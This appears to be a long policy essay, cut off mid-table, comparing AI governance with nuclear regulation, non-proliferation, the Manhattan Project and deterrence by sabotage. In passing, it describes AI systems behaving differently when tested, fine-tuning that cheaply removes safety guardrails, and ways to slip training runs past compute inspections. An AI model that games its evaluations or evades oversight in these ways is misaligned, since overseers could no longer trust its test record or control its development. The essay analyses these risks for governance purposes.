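Hatz found that researchers who study reactor rules are fairly optimistic about adapting them to AI. Some recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer would have to show that certain risks stay below a set level before going ahead. Others want a single oversight body with technical expertise, insurance for large accidents, and a predefined list of failures that companies must report.

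Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, also wants AI companies to follow nuclear practice but doubts their sincerity. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she contrasts Sam Altman's call for licences for more powerful future models with his complaint that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones. A nuclear regulator would not make that distinction. It checks every part of a plant, down to the concrete, because small faults can combine into large ones. Khlaaf concludes that companies unable to trace and control the harms of today's AI, such as discrimination and disinformation, are not ready to control larger ones.

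That is a good argument about competence, but the idea that AI's harms compound, as faults in a reactor do, needs more support. At Three Mile Island, the valve and the core were parts of the same cooling circuit. Someone would have to show a similar connection between, say, a biased hiring program and a loss of human control. Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, suggest such connections for disinformation and job losses, but not every present harm leads to a worse one.

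The dispute is sharpest over the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Several AI companies have adopted the term. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies have reversed the order of the steps. In nuclear practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the safety case then shows that the plant meets that standard. Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the target. In other frameworks, companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how large that is or how small its probability must be.

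They also doubt that anyone can write a safety case for a general-purpose model. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and nobody certifies vehicles in general. This doubt seems right, and it would push regulators toward approving uses of AI, such as running a power grid, rather than models. But one model may have thousands of uses, and if a model escaped its owner's control, none of the approved uses would cover what it did.

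Engineers grade safety equipment by how often it fails when someone needs it. Equipment in the lowest of four grades fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, and equipment in the highest fails less than 0.01 per cent of the time. An AI safeguard that blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests would get the lowest grade. Even that grade could be too high, because the grades assume that the need for the equipment arises by chance, whereas an attacker keeps trying until something works.

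Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat worries about an AI system's aims as speculation with no place in safety engineering. A valve works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so engineers can use its test record to predict how it will perform in use. If an AI system behaves differently under test, its test record is less useful, and a safety case would have to account for that. Reactor rules don't show how to do this, because reactor designers never had the problem.

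### Did the rules save lives or cost them?

Many people who want nuclear-style rules for AI assume the rules worked for reactors. Verdict, a trade publication, credits "extremely stringent regulation and inspection" for humanity's reasonable success in preventing nuclear disasters, and recommends similar treatment for any AI that might match human abilities. The death toll supports this. Even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution.

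Critics of the rules use the same figures to argue that if reactors are so much safer than coal, every reactor that fear or regulation prevented probably left more coal burning and more people dead. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. Economists estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal replaced some of the lost power.

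Both readings can be partly right. Containment buildings and better training surely saved lives, while other rules may have added years of delay for very little safety. Regulation was also not the only cause of the high cost. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and loans had become expensive. In the same period, France's state-owned utility built a large fleet of reactors by repeating a few standard designs.

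AI has become a reason to relax reactor rules. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, though a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and takes ten to twenty years to develop. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk. *Safety meltdown*, in People's World, reports that a related order called for at least three experimental reactors to start by 4 July 2026. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government is using an AI race to discard limits that date from the nuclear arms race. Some scientists think the model exaggerates the danger of low doses, and others think it understates it. Guerra and Khlaaf's stronger objection is that the order offered no tested replacement.

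A similar argument about AI would have to show that restricting it causes harm, as replacing reactors with coal did. Economists could estimate how many people died from the use of coal instead of reactors, but nobody can tell in advance whether strict AI licensing would mostly delay things like new drugs or systems that put thousands of people out of work.

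## Can AI be controlled as nuclear material is?

A government can regulate reactors by itself, but keeping nuclear material out of bombs takes an agreement between governments that don't trust each other. Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" want this kind of agreement. Governments settled for the IAEA after a much more ambitious scheme had failed.

### The plan to own the uranium

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. Two months later the American government asked for a plan from a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer was the main technical adviser and, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), wrote most of the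 plan.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 explains why the committee unanimously rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. Making reactor fuel involves most of the same steps as making bombs, so other countries would have little more than a country's promise that it would stop in time. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion might need 300 of them, questioning staff of every rank and keeping track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also have to know as much as the people they were trying to catch, and people with that knowledge would be unlikely to want such dreary work. Worst of all, each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

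The committee therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on explosives. Countries could still do other research and run the safer kinds of reactor under licence. Inspection would then be fairly simple, because a country that mined uranium by itself would already be breaking the rules, whatever it planned to do with the uranium. Other governments would also find out early enough to act, which *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists among its six requirements for a workable plan.

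All this depended on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that if atomic energy came from clay or iron, protecting the world from its misuse would be vastly harder.

The Soviet Union had shown little interest from the start. When the three powers' foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. President Truman would not give up American bombs on trust. He chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Before presenting it, Baruch added sanctions against violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

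The Soviet Union rejected this at once and proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first and controls later. The Americans refused because they rightly feared that someone would build bombs in secret. Soviet scientists were already working on one with the help of spies at Los Alamos. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

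The IAEA, which followed in 1957, owns no mines. By then geologists had found far more uranium than anyone had expected, so owning all of it was no longer practical. Countries keep their material and the agency checks what they do with it, which is close to the arrangement the committee had judged hopeless. The Nonproliferation Treaty made these checks compulsory for countries that gave up nuclear weapons. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them while they negotiated about disarmament.

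The results have been better than the committee would probably have predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea left it. Inspections don't fully explain why so few countries have the bomb, because many that could have built one relied on American protection instead. The bargain also backfired in some countries. Summerscales names India and Pakistan among those that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons.

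### How safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. A country without nuclear weapons first declares all its nuclear material and every site that holds any. The operators of those sites then account for the material much as a bank accounts for money. At the end of each period they work out the "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

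The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is never exactly zero, because nobody can measure perfectly. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. Its records could then be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, even if nobody had stolen anything. So the agency also relies on cameras and on seals that show whether someone has opened a container.

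Inspectors visit to weigh and sample the material, measure its radiation and compare what they find with the accounting records. The agency bases how often it checks on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. It aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, and a loss of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, within a year. Its staff report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a country to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

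The system has caught cheating, as in 1992, when samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But Iraq passed its inspections for years while it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors can't detect undeclared material by checking the accounts of declared material, so since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples there. Most countries have accepted it.

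### Chips as uranium

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. An international authority could inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Developers below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable, and that companies could start voluntarily. They wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

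Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also held up the IAEA as an example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recount in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

Inspectors need something to count, and most proposals would have them count chips. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues made a detailed case for this in 2024. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects, and the industry that makes them is very concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that Taiwan's TSMC uses to produce most of the world's advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want. Regulating AI through chips and data centres is called compute governance.

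Chips resemble enriched uranium more than uranium ore, because the factories that make them are scarce. Their main ingredient, silicon, is also a main ingredient of clay, so by the committee's 1946 reasoning about raw materials, controlling chips should be close to hopeless. But when uranium ore turned out to be common, governments concentrated on the difficult steps of enriching uranium and extracting plutonium.

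But a rival can learn to build a factory. Pakistan enriched its uranium with centrifuge designs that one of its engineers had taken from the Netherlands. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually. They also point to reports that smugglers have already brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China.

While the bottleneck lasts, every step of nuclear safeguards has a counterpart for AI chips. Owners would declare their chips and their largest training runs. An agency would compare manufacturers' sales with the chips it found in data centres. Inspectors would visit those data centres, check the chips' activity logs against the electricity bill, and report any discrepancy to the governments that had signed. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, Baker argues that verification need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided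 agreements concentrate on hardware and researchers develop the methods in advance. Chips should even be easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate items and don't leave residue in pipes.

The comparison has a more basic flaw, which is that chips don't become part of the model they train. Plutonium does become part of the bomb, so a country that can account for all its material has no secret bomb. Training a model produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with access can copy onto a few drives even if inspectors can account for every chip. Klyman and Piliero add that a little further training on dangerous data can cheaply remove a model's safety guardrails. Running a model still takes chips, though far fewer than training it does. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed hard limits on the computing power for running models as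 well as for training them, which would cover part of this gap.

Chips also give off no radiation. An IAEA inspector can use a detector to tell enriched uranium from natural uranium, and a swab from a wall can reveal what a plant did years earlier. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is being used to design proteins or train a forbidden model. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their power use and heat, but these show only that the chips are running.

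Private companies also do most AI development. Firms built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. An AI treaty would bind governments, which would have to control their companies. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing a rule from the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear inspectors have another advantage, a hard line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, but the same AI model can help with both medicines and nerve agents. The nuclear line was less clear than this suggests. The 1946 committee called the two uses "in much of their course interchangeable", and centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. The line exists largely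 because governments drew it, for instance when the United States offered countries reactor fuel on condition that they did not enrich their own.

For AI, a threshold on the size of a training run would serve the same purpose and be no more arbitrary than many other legal limits. The greater difficulty is how much countries would have to give up. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can have it without enriching uranium itself. A country that agreed to stay below an AI threshold might fall behind in almost every industry. Even in 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that an international monopoly over all atomic energy would disrupt so much of American industry that agreement might be impossible.

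Finally, several of the studies that Hatz reviews point out that AI has had no Hiroshima to frighten governments into agreement, but this overstates Hiroshima's effect. Although fear of the bomb got governments to discuss the Baruch Plan, the plan failed, and the Nonproliferation Treaty took until 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both had an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

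### Nonproliferation or resilience?

Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime an export cartel. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. It also helps that a bomb is valuable almost regardless of quality, since even a crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. AI, by contrast, becomes more useful gradually as it improves. If a free model one generation behind is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, denying them the best chips will not prevent much.

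Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The exception is important to their case because superintelligence is what Altman and his co-authors wanted the agency for. An agency that dealt with a handful of giant projects could be worth having even if it left alone the models that everyone uses, as OpenAI's proposal did.

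The critics propose alternatives. Klyman and Piliero would restrict how countries use AI, because they doubt that anyone can control who has it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither could stop the other from learning how to hack. Klyman and Piliero also think countries could announce large training runs, much as the American and Soviet navies had to announce dangerous manoeuvres under an agreement on incidents at sea. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for particular industries, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

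The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of nonproliferation. Because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, they expect that too many people will eventually be able to train one for any treaty to stop them. They also argue that restrictions would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, and that a society relying on those companies' security would be badly exposed if that security failed even once. They would rather strengthen defences at the point of attack. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and software makers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

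In 1945 governments turned to international control because they saw no defence against the bomb. Where a defence exists, as it does against fraud and many cyberattacks, the same reasoning supports building resilience instead. Defenders can learn from repeated small attacks, but they may not get a second chance after an engineered epidemic. For threats like this, restricting access to certain AI capabilities still seems worthwhile, even if it only delays their spread by a few years.

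Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that people can learn from it even where the two technologies differ. That defence also answers critics like these, because many of the researchers in the review don't want to copy nuclear institutions. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Hickey concludes from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that an AI treaty needs technical ways to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones.

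Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Encouraged by this, Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would allow advanced AI to spread to a limited extent under common rules, with a way to share the benefits. The defence works well for research of this kind, but less well for OpenAI's 2023 post, which named an existing agency as the model.

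### Three inspections or seven?

Even good inspectors leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a seismologist.

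Some simple arithmetic shows why neither number was obviously right. Suppose the instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would give them a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would give them 14 per cent. If the country cheated once a year for ten years, its chance of never being caught would be

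$$(1-0.06)^{10} \approx 54\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-0.14)^{10} \approx 22\%$$

Real inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But whether a government would risk a secret test with a 22 per cent chance of getting away with it depends on how badly it wants to test, which no instrument can measure. The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required site visits to verify.

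Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. Laboratories and data centres keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat compares them with chip inventories and asks for access when something doesn't match. The agreement gives each country warning of what the other is doing but doesn't require either to stop anything, which makes it easier to accept than a cap.

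Even so, the access that reassures one government can also show it what to steal or attack. If the other government limits that access, doubts remain, and opponents of the agreement at home can use them to demand more access. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations, but also infer secrets from the same records. Daley concludes that improving one part of the system can make another worse. Special hardware may help, since chips could use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing what it was for.

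Daley adds that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". A government that expects AI to give it a permanent lead has no reason to warn its rival. The 1946 committee had reached much the same view of nuclear rivalry, so it wanted to remove the rivalry before inspections began.

### Two tests of the inspection model

An agency with all these powers might face two quite different problems. A government or company might train a powerful model in secret, or AI might gradually take over the work of a ministry's officials.

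| Step | Secret training run | AI replaces the ministry's officials |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The owner leaves the run, or the chips, off the list | The ministry declares everything |
| Account | Manufacturers have sold more chips than the agency can find | Every chip is where it should be |
| Inspect | Logs have gaps, or a site uses more power than its declared work needs | The models have licences and work as intended |
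| Report | Possible violation | Full compliance |

Inspectors would have a fair chance of catching the secret run if it was large. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If a modern chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 116 days. With cooling, they would draw around 20 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town. An agency that checked once a year might arrive after the run had finished and the weights had left the building. The IAEA's monthly goal for plutonium would suit this case much better.

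A smaller training run is harder to detect. An owner could use smuggled chips or divide the work into pieces below the threshold. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the amount halved every year, after three years 1,250 chips could do what once took 10,000 chips the same time, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. Someone who steals a finished model's weights doesn't need a training run.

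The committee faced a similar problem in 1946, when nuclear science was changing from month to month. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says safeguards are possible despite constant progress, but only if the agency responsible for them does its own research and knows as much as the people it watches. An AI agency would have to hire researchers with that knowledge away from companies that pay the best of them millions of dollars.

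Suppose a ministry that decides who receives disability benefits buys AI models from reputable companies. The models are cheaper than officials and make fewer mistakes, so the ministry doesn't replace officials who retire. After ten years, nobody is left who can decide a difficult case or tell whether the system still follows the law. IAEA inspectors look for nuclear material that someone has diverted from peaceful use. A similar inspection of the ministry would find no diversion, because people lose influence there through the peaceful use itself.

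OpenAI's proposed agency would probably have no authority over this, because OpenAI wrote in its 2023 post that the agency should avoid matters that individual countries should settle. Among the critics' ideas, the industry standards that Horowitz and Kahn favour come closest to addressing it. A regulator of benefits systems could refuse to approve one that gave people no way to appeal to a human. The EU's AI Act already requires that people be able to oversee and override AI in sensitive uses, including decisions about public benefits. But regulators like these usually judge one system at a time, so they could still miss a gradual loss.

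The resilience Narayanan and Kapoor propose covers more of the problem, because it includes protecting democratic institutions and labour markets. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. That seems clearly right for the ministry, since no foreign inspector can make it keep its staff.

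Some nuclear practices could still be useful if the ministry tracked its reliance on AI instead of counting chips. It could declare which decisions it makes without a human, and publish how many of its staff could still make them. It could switch the system off for a week each year to check whether payments still went out, as hospitals test their emergency generators. The IAEA times its inspections by how long a country would need to build a bomb, and the ministry could time its checks by how long its staff would need to take over the work. If a new official needs two years of training, the ministry needs a warning two years before its last experienced official retires.

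### Limits and bans in 2026

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's heads, Altman and Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Any inspection system would need rules for all three.

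They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a few days earlier. It shows how well a model predicts text. If *N* is the number of words in a test and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies call *L* the loss and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

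Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). This is Daley's problem on a small scale, because a company that publishes figures to reassure outsiders also informs its rivals. Within days, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with his own company's figures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because they learn a good deal in a later stage, reinforcement learning, that doesn't affect it. A company could also manipulate the measure, and a limit based on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

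Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, from the same week, suggests how large the gap is. It compares freely downloadable models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on a combined index of ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because companies would presumably put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover. A limit would therefore need several measures, much as the IAEA does not rely on accounting records alone.

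Some politicians want a ban instead. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine *Reason* objected that this would criminalize some of today's AI. A ban spares governments from arguing over each new step, but they still have to define what they are banning, and an American law would not bind other countries.

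In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Kaplan also writes that developers must avoid this unless humans oversee it. An inspector would find it very hard to detect, because the AI would use the same chips as the engineers who work beside it.

Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as people became more capable. By the same logic, governments should tighten them when people lose skills to AI, as the ministry's officials did. Perplexity can't show that loss, because it measures only the model. In another 2026 post, Altman and Pachocki wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called for an international body. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that this body would have the power to slow the development of the most advanced models, but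 an ordinary model would be enough for the ministry's officials to lose their skills.

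## What follows when states treat AI as a Manhattan Project?

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on AI, but some American officials want the government to speed up its development. In a report on 19 November 2024, a bipartisan commission that advises Congress made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches or beats people at all intellectual work. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

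### From recommendation to budget

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) asked for the government to have the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

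The language spread among US officials in 2025. In February the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department later wrote on X that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. In November President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

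The order's requirements are more modest. The Department of Energy had to list at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and, within 270 days, try to show a shared computing platform working on one of them. The order doesn't mention AGI or grant a DX rating, and everything in it depends on funding from Congress.

*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by November 2026. Companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to their models and other help. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in 2027, but both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft allows about $468 million for related work.

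Most of that $1.2 billion would have come out of the existing budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, whose biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its funding (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). Science spending as a whole would have risen by 1.4 per cent. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

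Little secrecy followed either. The order tells the department to vet users and follow the rules on classified information, but the department publishes the names of the teams it pays. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 grants worth $159 million for work including a simulation of an experimental fusion machine, a larger database of RNA structures and better maps of underground heat. The first year produced 297 projects. During the war, only a few leaders of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project's money was for, whereas Gil went straight from his interview with Wilkinson to Capitol Hill to ask for more funding.

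The Manhattan Project comparison was mostly rhetoric. The government got a large and probably useful science programme, which would have been easier to judge under a plainer name.

### A project without a finish line

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from around 2019, the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argued that physicists had done most of the necessary science before the project began in 1942. The remaining problems were hard but clear, such as how to separate enough uranium-235 and how to make plutonium explode properly. The project also had a nearly unlimited budget and an unusual concentration of experts, many of them refugees from Europe, and it was driven by the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

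Two of Martin and Halina's points are now dated. They wrote that no AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, which was worth about $30 billion when they were writing. AI companies now spend far more than that on data centres every year. They also thought a crash programme was too risky while nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. Developers still don't understand those principles well, but they have kept improving their models, largely by using more computing power.

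Their point about the goal is stronger. Everyone at the Trinity test knew that the bomb worked, but researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, similarly objects that nobody could say when an AI Manhattan Project was finished. The commission's own definition doesn't settle this, because it describes AGI as "as good as or better than human capabilities", then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equalled an average person at everything would meet only the first half of that definition.

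| | Manhattan Project | The commission's AGI programme | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The US military | The government, alongside the companies' other customers | About 15 agencies, with universities and companies |
| Product | An atomic bomb | AI that equals or surpasses people at everything | 297 research projects in the first year |
| Sign of success | The Trinity explosion | None that experts agree on | Doubling scientific productivity within a decade |
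| Money | $2 billion at the time | No figure | Over $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from companies |

A programme with no defined endpoint is hard to stop. Its directors can always say they need more time, and if a rival announces AGI first, they can say the rival's system doesn't qualify. The Genesis Mission does have a target, but "scientific productivity" is also hard to measure.

### The case for a public project

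Supporters can answer that the name matters less than what a government could add, such as faster permits for power plants, funding for research that brings no quick profit, and priority for its own chip orders. It could also vet staff and isolate the most sensitive work, though Ord's history of Los Alamos suggests that the main ideas would leak within two years. Kuiken notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also relied on contracts with industry, so an AI project wouldn't require the government to take over the companies.

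The best argument for a Manhattan Project for AI is public control, because a few unelected executives now make decisions that could affect everyone. Asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. This doesn't address the danger, since American ownership would not make an uncontrollable AGI any safer. His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver, asked about regulation, said he would worry more if the country were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

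The contracts the commission proposed would also leave the companies with much of their power. If the government ran the project itself, it would take over more of that power, so it matters who in the government would give the orders.

In her September 2026 essay on the Manhattan Project mindset, Gibbons compares the American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, with the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

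She also explains where the comparison fails. A missile kills people within the hour, while a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it. That leaves time to correct some mistakes, at least when the model runs only on the company's own computers. A president, unlike a company's leader, has to face voters. Moving AGI into the government would add that check, but the decision would still rest with one person if the government copied nuclear command.

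Gibbons considers two more parts of the nuclear comparison, safety and the Manhattan Project framing, and concludes that the American government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme is meant to speed up development, so it would leave the government less time to do this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, also opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that satellites would spot the huge data centres and that China would respond by racing or attacking. They prefer a model based on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower attacked because the other could destroy it in return. They call the AI version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

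1. A state makes a bid for lasting dominance, probably by letting AI do nearly all the research on better AI.
2. Its rivals find out through satellites, informers or hacked phones and messages.
3. The rivals conclude that they lose either way. If the bid succeeds, the state can dictate to them, and if it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.
4. They sabotage the project, secretly at first, by spoiling a training run. If that fails they move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to bombing the data centres.
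5. The state foresees all this and doesn't make the bid.

The paper argues that the major powers are already more or less in this position. It recommends that governments keep the position stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and accepting some inspection.

MAD depended on at least three conditions, and MAIM meets them only in part.

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
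|---|---|---|
| Survivable retaliation | Submarines can fire back after an attack | Sabotage has to come before the bid succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late |
| Clear red lines | A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else once it lands | AI doing nearly all AI research looks much like people using AI for research |
| Known attackers | Radar and satellites can usually trace a missile | Secret sabotage can look like another state's work, or like an ordinary failure |

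The second condition is the hardest to meet. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how the Americans discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949, when paper filters on aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the air. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it. A superintelligence will give off no such particles, so governments may recognise one only gradually, after arguing about whether the term applies.

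AI could also weaken the first condition for MAD itself. If a very capable system could find submarines from tiny changes in the sea, a country might no longer be sure it could retaliate. According to the same essay, AI should also help submarines hide, for example through underwater drones that imitate them, so neither hiding nor detection may keep a clear advantage for long.

### An example with two states

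Suppose state A is deciding whether to pursue superintelligence in secret, and state B can sabotage the attempt. The payoffs below are invented, and 0 represents the present situation.

| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back and B leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |
| A makes its bid and succeeds | +10 | −10 |
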